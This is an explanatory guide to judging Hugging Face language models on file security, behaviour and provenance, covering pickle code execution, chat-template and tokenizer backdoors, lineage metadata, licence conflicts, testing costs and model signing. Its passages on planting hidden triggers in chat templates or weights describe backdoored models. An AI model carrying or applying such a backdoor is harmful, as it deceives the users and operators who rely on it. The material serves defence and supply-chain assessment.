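# Choosing a language model from Hugging Face by security and safety: where models come from and how they are checked

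## What a downloaded model contains and what can be wrong with it

Hugging Face is a company, founded in 2016 to make a chatbot, that now runs the largest public collection of machine-learning models. The collection, known as the Hub, also holds datasets and hosted applications, and users upload most of its contents. Suppose a team wants a language model (software that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) to draft replies to customers on its own servers. The Hub has more than three million models, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, up from one million in September 2024, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face is growing fast*. Many of them are not language models. Flux and Stable Diffusion, for example, generate images.

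The team downloads a repository, which is a folder containing the model itself along with related files, documentation and a history of every earlier version.

### The files in a repository

The largest files hold the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Eight billion weights take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. The weights can't run code, but some of the files that store them can when loaded. The weights largely determine how the model responds, but nobody can predict its responses by reading them.

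A small configuration file gives the model's dimensions, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for loading models, uses these to build a model with random weights, then replaces them with the trained ones (Hugging Face, *Loading models*). The file is plain text, but some settings, described in *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025), can open other files or fetch a model from another repository. An attacker who edits one can send users to a malicious copy. The paper's scanner checks whether the repository named in such a setting matches the one that holds the file. A mismatch alone is weak evidence of an attack, because a legitimate derivative model may still have its parent's name there.

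The tokenizer cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each a number. The model receives only those numbers, so changing the tokenizer changes what the model reads and writes. In one attack from *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026), a model with a planted token worked normally, but adopting its vocabulary broke a second model. On an ordinary prompt, the second model repeated the planted token for all 256 tokens of its reply.

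The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the text a model receives, with markers to show who said what. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, point out that it runs at every call and can contain conditions and loops. Someone who alters it can therefore add instructions to the model's input whenever a certain phrase appears, without changing the weights or anything else. This creates a backdoor, meaning that the model behaves normally until a hidden trigger, here the phrase, makes it behave badly. Backdoors can also be built into the weights. A template should not be able to run commands on the computer, but in 2024 a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a package for running models locally, allowed this. Restrictions on what templates may do fixed the flaw, but they don't prevent added instructions, which are ordinary text.

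Some repositories also include Python code, because the model has a design that Transformers does not cover. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hub repositories, or 1.74%. They identified it partly by file names, so the number of repositories that need the code is probably somewhat lower. About 64% of these models generate text, which makes them candidates for the team choosing a model. The paper's example is DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model. Its repository has a Python file that defines the configuration and can run when a user loads the model with `trust_remote_code=True`. The publisher's code can then do anything on the machine that any other Python program there can do. Files whose names begin with `modeling_`, `tokenization_` or `configuration_` are the ones to read first. Hugging Face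 advises users to specify the exact version they load, so that the code cannot change after someone has reviewed it.

The last part is the model card, the model's documentation page. It doesn't run any code or affect the model's behaviour. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, it should cover intended uses, limitations, training data and test results, and a block of metadata at the top gives the licence and the parent model. But the publisher fills all of this in and may leave out sections or publish no card at all, according to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*.

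### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

Whether weights are safe to load depends on their file format. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides formats into code-based ones, which contain instructions for rebuilding an object, and data-based ones, which contain only values in a fixed layout.

Pickle is a code-based, general Python format, long the usual one for models made with the PyTorch library. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out in order, keeping intermediate results on a stack. One instruction, `GLOBAL`, fetches a function by name. Another, `REDUCE`, takes a function and its arguments off the stack and calls it. Ordinary model files use both to rebuild their blocks of numbers. But `GLOBAL` can fetch almost any function on the machine, including the one that passes commands to the operating system, so a malicious file can run a command while it loads, before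 anyone has typed a prompt. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* includes a harmless demonstration in which a doctored file prints a taunt and then delivers the expected data intact. If the file printed nothing, the victim would not notice the attack.

Code inside a weights file is not always malicious, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. This makes it hard for a file scanner, software that inspects model files for dangerous content, to tell harmful files from harmless ones. Hugging Face scans every file whenever a publisher changes a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning* page, and uses a tool named PickleScan for pickles. When Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan on 706 harmless models, it flagged 177 of them, a false alarm rate (the share of harmless items wrongly flagged) of 25.1%.

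Publishers still upload models as pickle files. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories that were less than about a year old and had more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found at least one pickle-based model file in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers of those 929 included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Older repositories also contain pickle files, because publishers who convert a model to a newer format often leave the pickle copy in place. *PickleBall* (2025) reports 1.70 billion downloads a month from repositories with both formats. That figure overstates the danger, because Transformers loads the safer file when there is one, but users of other software may still open the pickle copy.

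The safer file is usually safetensors, which holds only weights and runs no code on loading. It begins with a header of at most 100 megabytes that describes each block of numbers, and the raw numbers follow. In 2023 the research group EleutherAI, Hugging Face and the company Stability AI arranged an outside audit, which found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. By April 2026 safetensors was the Hub's default format, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). The format protects only against code hidden in the weights file. Weights with a hidden trigger still load normally, and a repository can pair safetensors weights with Python code that does whatever its author likes.

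GGUF is a file format for people who run models on their own computers. It packs the weights, settings, tokenizer and chat template into a single file. Because the format is data-based, the weights load without running Python, but the template still runs at every call. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on the Hub in April 2026, in about 180,000 repositories. Few users look at the templates in them. The software company Splunk writes in *Trust at Inference Time* that an earlier warning prompted its own survey of templates. Splunk adds that the warning had not demonstrated widespread abuse, but people were alarmed by how little they could see. GGUF files also have fields for the author, the organisation and the person who quantized the model. The specification, reproduced in Debian's *gguf.md*, defines these fields as plain text, and whoever makes the file can type any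 name there.

### How one model becomes another

Most teams will not want a model as it first left training. Other people adapt it, and each model they make from a base model is called a derivative. Here is an invented chain of four repositories.

| Repository | Publisher | What the publisher did | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron-8B | Northlake, a company | Trained a model from scratch on general text | A base model that continues text but does not reliably follow requests |
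| Heron-8B-Instruct | Northlake | Fine-tuned it on example conversations | A model that answers requests and refuses some |
| Heron-8B-Helpdesk | A hobbyist | Fine-tuned that on support tickets | A better fit for the team's job, with refusals that may have changed |
| Heron-8B-Helpdesk-GGUF | A second stranger | Quantized the weights from 16 bits to 4 | A file of about 4 gigabytes in place of 16 |

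Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data, which changes its weights. The hobbyist could also have published an adapter, a small set of extra weights used together with the original model. In the common LoRA method, an adapter for a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights consists of two thin grids, and the software adds their product to the original grid. If the thin grids are 16 numbers wide, they hold 131,072 numbers in total, under 1% of the 16.8 million in the original. An adapter therefore works only with the exact model it was made for, and *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026) lists that model's precise version and chat template as essential documentation. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, for example by averaging them.

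Quantization means storing weights at lower precision so that a model needs less memory. In the simplest scheme, each weight *w* is stored as a whole number *q* = round(*w*/*s*), where *s* is a step size shared by a group of weights, and the software later uses *q* × *s* in place of *w*. With a step of 0.05, a weight of 0.137 is stored as 3 and used as 0.15. Because nearly every weight changes slightly, even an untampered quantized copy does not match, byte for byte, anything that Northlake or the hobbyist released, so the team cannot verify it by comparing files. The team could repeat the conversion from a parent model it trusts, but then it would not need the stranger's copy.

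Even so, people usually run copies made by strangers. Fogel and colleagues write that companies typically release their models at full precision and leave it to community members to make the GGUF files that people run. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* suggests putting quantized versions in a separate repository and naming the parent model in the `base_model` metadata field. The Hub then displays the link and labels it as a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized version or a merge. Chains of these links record a model's lineage, meaning the models it descends from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* used the Hub's metadata to study family trees across 1.86 million models and found that the trees vary widely in size and shape.

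### Three questions in the word "safe"

If someone on the team asks whether Heron-8B-Helpdesk-GGUF is safe, they could be asking about security, safety in the narrower sense, or provenance. Security is whether the files can harm the machine that loads them. Safety in the narrower sense is whether the model behaves acceptably in the job the team has for it. Provenance is the record of who made the model, what they made it from, and whether the files are the ones they released.

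Security, behaviour and provenance each call for different evidence. File formats and scanner results help readers assess security. Red-team tests use sets of hostile or risky prompts to show how a model behaves. Evidence of provenance comes from signatures, lineage and sometimes a bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of a model's components, sources and licences. Good evidence on one question can be worthless on another. For example, a publisher can sign an upload cryptographically, but Hugging Face states that the signature guarantees where a file came from, not that it is harmless.

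A model can pass on any two counts and fail on the third. Imagine a university group that publishes its own well-behaved model under its own name, along with a Python file that fetches an extra component from the internet on loading and never checks what arrives. Nobody in the group means any harm, yet whoever gains control of that download can run code on the team's servers. Carelessness of this general kind is common. An automated code checker that Siddiq and colleagues ran on the Hub's loading code reported 4,415 downloads without an integrity check, though such tools report risky patterns and many of these will not be exploitable. (A hijacked account, one of the attacks the same researchers describe, is a murkier case. The weights may be genuine, but the malicious code beside them is not the maintainer's, so the repository fails on provenance as well as security.)

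A hobbyist might fine-tune Heron-8B-Instruct until it no longer refuses anything, say so in the model card, name the parent model and upload only safetensors files. The files are harmless to load and the description is true, but the model will write abuse on request. A researcher who studies abusive text might want that, but it is a risk for a company that puts the model in front of customers.

Finally, a start-up may claim to have trained a model from scratch when it only lightly fine-tuned another company's model, whose licence forbids commercial use. A team that downloads the model could find that the files are clean and the model does well on every test, then use it commercially and breach the licence without knowing it. If researchers later find a flaw in the original model, the team will have no reason to think that the warning applies to the model it is using.

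## How many models there are and what checking them all would cost

The number of models on the Hugging Face Hub, where Heron-8B-Helpdesk-GGUF would be listed, has tripled since September 2024. It rose from 2.43 million at the start of 2026 to 2.96 million by the end of July. Hugging Face published these two figures in a report on 14 August, according to Fortune (2026), and The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) summarizes the report. In late October, Hugging Face's *Models* page showed a count of 3,192,960.

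Checking every model would also mean keeping up with new ones. In early 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights put the rate at about 140 an hour, or 3,360 a day. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted 2,669,509 repositories on the Hub on 28 February 2026. Subtracting those created before September leaves 733,656 new ones, or about 4,050 a day. The Hub's total grew more slowly, by about 2,500 a day from January to July, but that figure is net of repositories that were deleted or made private. The calculations below use 3,000 a day.

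AI agents now make some of these uploads. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), about one in seven new repositories (models, datasets and applications combined) in September 2026 came from software that identified itself as an agent. Growth therefore depends less than it used to on how many people are willing to publish models.

### How many of them generate text

The task labels on the Hub are a poor guide to how many of these are language models. Of the 30 models on Hugging Face's trending list in late October, 12 were labelled "text generation". Another seven were labelled "image-text-to-text", which means they accept pictures as well as words. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was one of those seven, yet a GGUF copy of it from another publisher was labelled "text generation". Counting only the models with the text-generation label would therefore miss some of the best-known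 models a team might use to answer customers, but include copies of them.

The company MoClaw found the text-generation label on 222 of the 1,000 top models it tracked. The same share of the whole Hub would be about 700,000 models, but this is a guess at the order of magnitude because the top thousand may be very different from the rest. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) focuses on about 1,500 mainline open language models from developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta.

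Derivatives account for much of the difference. By August the Hub had 151,448 models based on Qwen, Alibaba's model family. The number was growing by 180 to 210 a day, according to Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research. The Qwen team itself published 54 of 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, according to The AI Wire.

### Most models have almost no users

In the same summer report, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Out of 2.96 million models, about 2.53 million are hardly used and about 44,400 get nearly all the downloads. Downloads are also concentrated among a few publishers. In an analysis on Hugging Face's blog, the 50 most downloaded publishers accounted for 80% of the Hub's downloads.

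An earlier report by Hugging Face (2026), from March, said that only about half of models had fewer than 200 downloads. The two figures are hard to reconcile. If half of two million models had reached 200 downloads by March, at least a million should have been above that line in August, since a lifetime total can't fall. The summer figure leaves room for only about 430,000. Either publishers deleted a great many well-used models or, more likely, the two reports counted differently. Other studies also suggest a very long tail. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, collected 2,942,466 model records and found 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, or 3.3%. (The share is lower than the summer report's figures would suggest, probably because the download number the Hub supplies to such studies covers only the past month.)

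Most users therefore need far fewer models to be checked. Carefully checking 44,400 repositories would cover nearly every download, and checking the 1,500 mainline language models would cover those from which a large share of the derivatives are made. People already sort models by hand on roughly this scale. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of notable open models, lists 817 from 270 organisations, though it selects them for importance, not safety.

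These numbers are less reassuring for the helpdesk team. Its base model is probably among the 44,400, but a hobbyist's fine-tune for support tickets probably isn't. The most downloaded models are also an odd fit for the team. None of the top 25 was published in 2026, and 13 date from 2022. One of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. It turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings, but it can't write replies.

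The least-used 98.5% of repositories get only 0.8% of the Hub's downloads, but that is still at least 28 million over the same seven months, and an attacker who wants to get into one particular company needs only one of them. This estimate is based on a total of at least 3.5 billion downloads for the whole Hub, counting only all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and the Qwen models, which had about two billion according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*.

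Some repositories would need little checking. Wu and colleagues found that half of the 1,935,844 repositories in their inventory that were more than six months old were smaller than 300 megabytes, and that repositories without model files were often small. But adapters are also small and can change a model's behaviour, so it would be unsafe to skip every repository below a certain size. Among the larger repositories, only 7% had two or more likes.

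### What a download count leaves out

A download on the Hub is a request for certain files, and one person can make thousands of these requests. A company that rebuilds its software fifty times a day, for example, may fetch the same model each time. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas*, citing Hugging Face's documentation, explains that automated tools add to the count, that some formats and full-repository downloads can produce duplicates, and that a download doesn't prove anyone has used the model.

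Download totals vary greatly with how downloads are counted. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used a stricter measure than the raw count and counted 1.7 billion unique downloads for the entire Hub over its whole history. The raw count gives all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone nearly as many in seven months. For Qwen, Alibaba claimed more than three billion downloads, while Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion. The Russian article *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (2026) notes that Alibaba also distributes models on its own platform, ModelScope, which Hugging Face's figures leave out.

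One reasonable argument for still preferring popular models is that if thousands of people use a file, one of them will probably notice when it does something odd. This works best for faults that show up in ordinary use, and badly for a hidden trigger, which ordinary use may never set off. Download counts can also overstate how many people are looking, because much of the traffic may come from machines and attackers can fake the counts.

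Popularity may partly reflect presentation. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier to tell heavily downloaded models from the rest using 31 features, such as the length of the model card, the number of files and the size of the model. None of the features measured how a model behaves, yet given one popular and one unpopular model at random, the classifier would rank the popular one higher about 86% of the time. This doesn't show that long model cards cause downloads, since well-known publishers may write longer cards.

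A copy of a model can also have more downloads than the original. In late October, Hugging Face listed 1.38 million downloads for the GGUF copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 117,000 for DeepSeek's own repository. Duplicate counting may exaggerate the gap, but a programme that tested only original releases could still miss the copy that many people load.

### What it would cost to test everything

Suppose a behaviour test takes one hour on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs these models, and a GPU costs $2 an hour to rent. Testing three million models once would then cost $6 million, which a large company could afford. With 1,000 GPUs, the company would finish in 125 days, but publishers would add another 375,000 models in that time.

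Suppose also that a human expert spends one hour on each model. At 2,000 working hours a year, three million models would take 1,500 person-years, and keeping up with 3,000 new models a day would take about 550 full-time reviewers. An hour might only be enough to read the model card, look through any Python code and see whether the named parent model is plausible. An AI agent could do much of this reading for less, but someone would then have to check how often the agent was wrong.

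The table compares these two checks with a file scan. All its prices and times are illustrative assumptions. The scan takes one minute on an ordinary processor at 5 cents an hour, the red-team test takes one GPU-hour at $2, and the expert works for one hour at $100.

| Check | One model | 44,400 most-used models | 3 million models | Each day's 3,000 new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File scan | Under $0.01 | $37 | $2,500 | $2.50 |
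| Red-team test | $2 | $88,800 | $6 million | $6,000 |
| Expert review | $100 | $4.4 million | $300 million | $300,000 |

The assumptions could be off by a factor of ten without changing how the checks rank by cost. Hugging Face already scans every file on the Hub, so the cheapest check is possible at this scale. It is also the narrowest, since scanning files can't show whether a model will insult a customer.

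A red-team test costs more because someone has to run the model, and the $2 covers only models that fit on one GPU, such as Heron-8B at 16 gigabytes. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 763 billion weights, which take up about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each. A tester would need 20 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the hour would cost $40. Downloading the models also takes time. If the average model were the size of Heron-8B, three million of them would total 48 million gigabytes and take about 18 months to download at one gigabyte per second.

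If the software produces 1,000 tokens a second across many simultaneous prompts and a reply averages 300 tokens, one GPU-hour yields 12,000 replies. If none of them is harmful, a standard statistical rule puts the true rate of harmful replies below 3 in 12,000, or 1 in 4,000, with 95% confidence. A helpdesk that uses the model to answer 4,000 messages a day could still send about one harmful reply daily. The estimate applies only to prompts drawn from the same pool as the test prompts, so it doesn't rule out harmful replies to a trigger phrase that wasn't in the pool. The $2 for the GPU-hour also excludes the cost of judging 12,000 replies, which would take a second model or many people.

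Real projects run into limits well before three million models. Erfan and colleagues wanted to generate a bill of materials for each model, using a tool that collects metadata and documentation but does not test the model. Covering the whole Hub would have taken a lot of computing power, and Hugging Face limits how quickly anyone can send requests, so they kept only the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads.

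Access can be an obstacle too. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) describes a survey of the table in a model's weights that gives each token its starting numbers. The researchers used the safetensors header to find and fetch that table without downloading the whole model. They chose 313 repositories, mostly from the Hub's most downloaded text-generation models, but could read only 256. The others required permission, had no safetensors file or had tables larger than three gigabytes.

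Testers could save money by checking identical copies only once, but the saving may be modest, at least among popular models. The same survey found 280 distinct tables in a slightly larger set of 291 repositories, after excluding most quantized copies and adapters by name. Quantized copies and adapters make up much of the Hub, and testers can't assume that a parent model's result applies to them, because altered weights can give different answers. theCUBE Research advises companies to test quantized versions separately for this reason.

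### Why one pass would not be enough

A test result applies to one version of a repository, and publishers can change the repository at any time. Of the 30 models on Hugging Face's trending list in late October, eight had changed within the previous 24 hours, one of them eight minutes before. Many such changes only correct the model card. To know whether a result still applies, a tester needs a record of the exact version tested to compare with the current one. The tests need repeating only if the weights, template, settings or code have changed.

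Tests go out of date even when models don't change. If someone publishes a new way to hide code in a model file in June, a clean scan from March doesn't show whether a file uses it. Safety tests go out of date in the same way when someone publishes a new way to get models to answer requests they would normally refuse. Repeating the whole programme every three months would cost $24 million a year in GPU time and occupy 6,000 reviewers. For the 44,400 most-used models, the same schedule would cost about $355,000 a year and occupy about 90 reviewers.

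A team with five candidates would pay $10 for GPU time and spend five hours reading. It could even spend several days on each model, and repeat the checks whenever the publisher releases a new version.

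## What repositories say about where their models came from

If every publisher has filled in the `base_model` field, a visitor to Heron-8B-Helpdesk-GGUF can click through to the hobbyist's fine-tune, then to Heron-8B-Instruct, and finally to Northlake's original Heron-8B.

If the hobbyist left the field blank, the Hub would show no parent for Heron-8B-Helpdesk, and the team might never learn that Northlake was involved. If the hobbyist entered the wrong parent, the Hub would show that model in the family tree instead.

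Calling a model's lineage a "tree" is a slight simplification, because a merged model has two or more parents. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) treats lineage as a graph in which arrows link parents to children. The part of this graph drawn from the Hub's metadata had about 63,000 models in 28 separate families, and more than 65,000 arrows. If no model had more than one parent, there would be slightly fewer than 63,000 arrows, so the other 2,000 or so must come from merging. A team that picks a merged model has several ancestries to check, each with its own licence.

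### Most repositories name no parent

The fullest count comes from *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on saving disk space. It analysed all 2,751,212 model repositories on the Hub in March 2026 and found that 74.2% of them, about two million, had no lineage information. Even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% had none. Lineage matters for storage because a derivative's weights are often close to its parent's, so if the parent is identified, a storage system can keep it and record only the differences.

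Some of these blanks are correct, since a model trained from scratch has no parent. Such models would be rare if, as Lan and colleagues report, 99.6% of the Hub's models are fine-tuned derivatives, but that figure is hard to establish when most repositories don't name a parent. The most downloaded fifth contains about 550,000 repositories, twelve times as many as the 44,400 that get nearly all the downloads, so the gap may be smaller among the models people use most.

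Publishers don't seem to have got much better at naming the parent model. In 2025 Horwitz and colleagues reported that fewer than 30% of models named one, and the 2026 figure is 25.8%. The names given can also be wrong. According to Lan and colleagues, users frequently copy metadata from other repositories or edit it so that it no longer shows the true lineage. The hobbyist might have used someone else's model card as a template and forgotten to change the parent's name.

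Software can guess some of the missing entries. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) studied 317,133 language models and found that people who adapt a model change its configuration file in predictable ways. They often remove general text-generation settings, such as the one that controls randomness, and add settings specific to a task or to quantization. Classifiers trained on the names of these settings and on the repositories' tags predicted the model type correctly 97.7% of the time and the task label 91.3% of the time.

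More than half of the entries for licence and for method (such as fine-tuning, quantization or merging) were empty. After the classifiers filled them in, the researchers could trace 131,788 lineage chains by method, up from 31,795. Fine-tuning was much more common than the declared entries indicated, and many merges that had looked isolated were each one step in a longer history.

The classifiers help people who study the Hub as a whole more than they help the team, because they predict how someone made a child model from its parent but not which model the parent was. If the `base_model` field is blank, the team needs other evidence, such as statistical tests that compare the weights or outputs of two models.

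### Licences change from parent to child

Suppose Northlake releases Heron-8B-Instruct for non-commercial use only, and the hobbyist labels the fine-tune Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use. The hobbyist can't grant a right that Northlake has kept, so a company that relied on the label and used the fine-tune commercially could breach Northlake's licence.

Conflicts like this are common. Ajibode and colleagues found that 34.8% of the licence patterns along lineage chains were incompatible, or 36.8% when they included licences predicted by a classifier. With the predictions included, 40.4% of the conflicts were like Heron's, where a model with a commercial licence was derived from one with a non-commercial licence. Another 18.7% involved share-alike licences, which require derivatives to keep the same terms. The predictions are good enough to estimate how common conflicts are,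 but if a publisher stated no licence, a predicted one doesn't give anyone permission to use the model.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of the Hub's family trees by Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, found that as models are adapted, their licences tend to drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive or share-alike ones, often against the terms of the parent's licence. Model cards get shorter from parent to child and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Two children of the same parent also tend to resemble each other more than they resemble the parent, which suggests that people who adapt models keep making the same changes.

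Documentation therefore tends to be thinnest at the end of the chain, where the team is looking, but it isn't thorough elsewhere either. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues) examined 456,545 models that were ready for use in June 2024. Publishers had documented some kind of evaluation for 15.9% of them and risks for 2.2%. Among 789 models that had entered a public leaderboard, those with higher scores were less likely to have documented risks. A good ranking is thus no sign that the publisher has documented problems, or perhaps even looked for them.

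### What a bill of materials adds

If researchers found a flaw in Heron-8B, a company with a bill of materials for every model it runs could search those bills for the name instead of asking each department what it had installed. The search would find models derived from Heron-8B only if their bills listed it as the parent.

Erfan and colleagues generated bills for the 97,940 models they had kept, about 84% of which were labelled as text generation. They used a tool from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, which also scores each bill for completeness. The tool divides the fields into five categories, and each category has a weight. The points for a category are the weight multiplied by the share of fields that contain something:

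points = weight × (fields present ÷ fields in the category)

The table applies the formula to the average share of fields present in each category.

| Category | Weight | Average share present | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields, such as format and serial number | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata, such as supplier and purpose | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
| Basic identity and licence | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
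| Model-card information | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| Links to code, papers and downloads | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |

These add up to 57.00. The tool then deducts 10% if two or three critical fields are missing, or 20% if four or more are, and another 5% if five or more important fields are missing. After deductions, the mean score was 54.31 out of 100, and no bill scored above 68.7. The mean is close to 95% of 57.00, which is 54.15, so most of the bills probably lost 5%.

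The tool may be responsible for part of the low score. Seven of the model-card fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty in all 97,940 bills. Hugging Face asks publishers to describe intended uses and some of them do, so the tool is probably failing to pick the information up. The 19.5% for model-card information measures what the tool could extract, and publishers may have written more. Among the other fields, a licence appeared in 73.1% of the bills, training data in 39.4% and an assessment of safety risks in 9.8%.

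Fields that contain nothing useful also raise the score. Almost every bill had a description of the model, but only 211 of them (0.22%) had more than a placeholder.

Even a bill with a perfect score could be false, because the tool copies information from the repository and can't test it. The start-up that lightly fine-tuned another company's model and claims to have trained its own could fill in every field and outscore an honest hobbyist who left half of them blank. Redistributed and quantized copies of well-known models were prominent among the 269 models that tied for the highest score, so a copy uploaded by a stranger can score as high as any model on the Hub.

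A model's history is harder to fabricate if software writes the bill of materials during training. Erfan and colleagues describe a tool, AIBoMGen, that does this by recording the datasets, the computing environment and the resulting files, then signing the record. It can't help with models already trained without it.

### Copies made by third parties

Nearly all GGUF conversions of Qwen models come from people outside the Qwen team. The number of repositories that declare GGUF as their library grew by 464% in the first seven months of 2026, according to The AI Wire.

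Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized models and versions prepared for fine-tuning, is the third-largest source of derivatives on the Hub, after Qwen and Google, according to the Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Many people start from one of Unsloth's copies instead of the developer's own release. Two fine-tunes of the same Qwen model can therefore have different declared parents, and someone who lists only the direct children of Alibaba's repository will miss the one made from Unsloth's copy.

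A long record of widely used conversions is a reason to prefer one unfamiliar converter over another, but it doesn't prove that a particular file is faithful to the original. The team would want to know which exact version of the parent model the converter started from, what software they used, and whether the chat template is still the developer's. If the page doesn't give this information, the team can look for a conversion by the developer or make its own, which it would still have to test.

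### Country of origin

Some buyers also want to know which country a model comes from, which in the United States usually means whether it is Chinese. Lambert and Brand report that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. By that September, 63% of newly fine-tuned models on the Hub had a Chinese base model, according to a Stanford analysis described in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*.

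On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies that use Chinese models. The report covers Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, so its decision was similar to the one the helpdesk team faces. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarizes the report as finding that the companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customize and good at the work.

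The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) point out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Their chairs also raise concerns about dependence, since some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect.

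Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls the last argument "a bit handwavy". Any AI system could have security problems that are hard to detect, and companies should plan for them wherever a model was made. Uren points out that DoorDash already does this by treating the model's outputs as untrusted and allowing only secure file formats, among other precautions. Uren sees a bigger risk that American developers will fail to compete with models that are good enough and far cheaper.

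For the helpdesk team, Uren is largely right about security. The team can't infer from a model's Chinese origin whether its weights contain a hidden trigger, and it would need to run the same tests on an American model. But origin can matter for reasons unrelated to how a model behaves. The chairs recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts. If that became law, a contractor might have to replace a model that had passed every test. So far the restriction is much narrower. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, an order made public in October 2026 bans DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies. Some companies may drop Chinese models without a law requiring it. Cursor, whose Composer 2 model is based on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese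 models because of "geopolitical risk".

A rule about origin is hard to apply when the publisher and the parent model come from different countries. Most American open models with more than 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 build on Chinese ones, according to Hugging Face's summer report. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) explains that the count includes quantized copies, format conversions and versions adapted to particular chips, so it doesn't show that American laboratories have mostly stopped making their own large models. AMD, for example, uploaded many conversions of very large models but no original of that size. American originals include Inkling from Thinking Machines Lab, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 series and Trinity-Large from Arcee AI.

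A company that bans Chinese publishers would accept an American publisher's conversion of a Chinese model but reject a Chinese hobbyist's fine-tune of Meta's Llama. To ban models derived from Chinese ones instead, it would need to know which models each one was built from, and most repositories don't list that information.

### What a signature proves

A cryptographic signature gives evidence of who released a set of files and whether anyone has changed them since. This evidence is better than a typed name, but narrower in scope. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool can use Sigstore, a free service that developers already use to sign open-source software. Meiklejohn and colleagues (2025) argue for using Sigstore to sign models in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*.

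Suppose Northlake signs Heron-8B-Instruct. The signing tool first runs every file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters, and changing a single weight produces a completely different code. The tool then lists the codes for all the files. Because the list covers the whole model folder, a change would show up even if an attacker replaced only the chat template.

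The tool then creates a private key and a public key to sign the list. Only the private key can make the signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. The public key doesn't show who owns it, so a Northlake employee logs in with a company account and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the key to that account. The certificate lasts about ten minutes. Northlake can delete the private key after signing so that nobody can steal it later.

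Finally, Sigstore records the signature in a public log designed so that nobody can alter or remove an entry without being noticed. The log shows that Northlake signed while the certificate was valid. Northlake can also monitor the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make, which might be the first sign that someone has broken into the account.

To check the download, the team's software recalculates the hashes, compares them with the signed list and verifies the signature, certificate and log entry. The team must also check the name on the certificate. Someone who registers a web address similar to Northlake's can produce a valid signature from it, so the team needs to know in advance which account Northlake signs with.

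A hash without a signature is weaker evidence. DoorDash checks its model files against hashes, according to Uren, which reveals any change made since someone recorded the hash. But if the hash comes from the same web page as the file, an attacker who controls the page can replace both.

None of this shows how a model behaves, since Northlake could unknowingly sign a model with a hidden trigger. Northlake's signature also wouldn't cover Heron-8B-Helpdesk-GGUF, which is a different file. The stranger who made the GGUF file could sign it, but this would prove only that the file was the stranger's. The team would still have to take the stranger's word for which model it came from.

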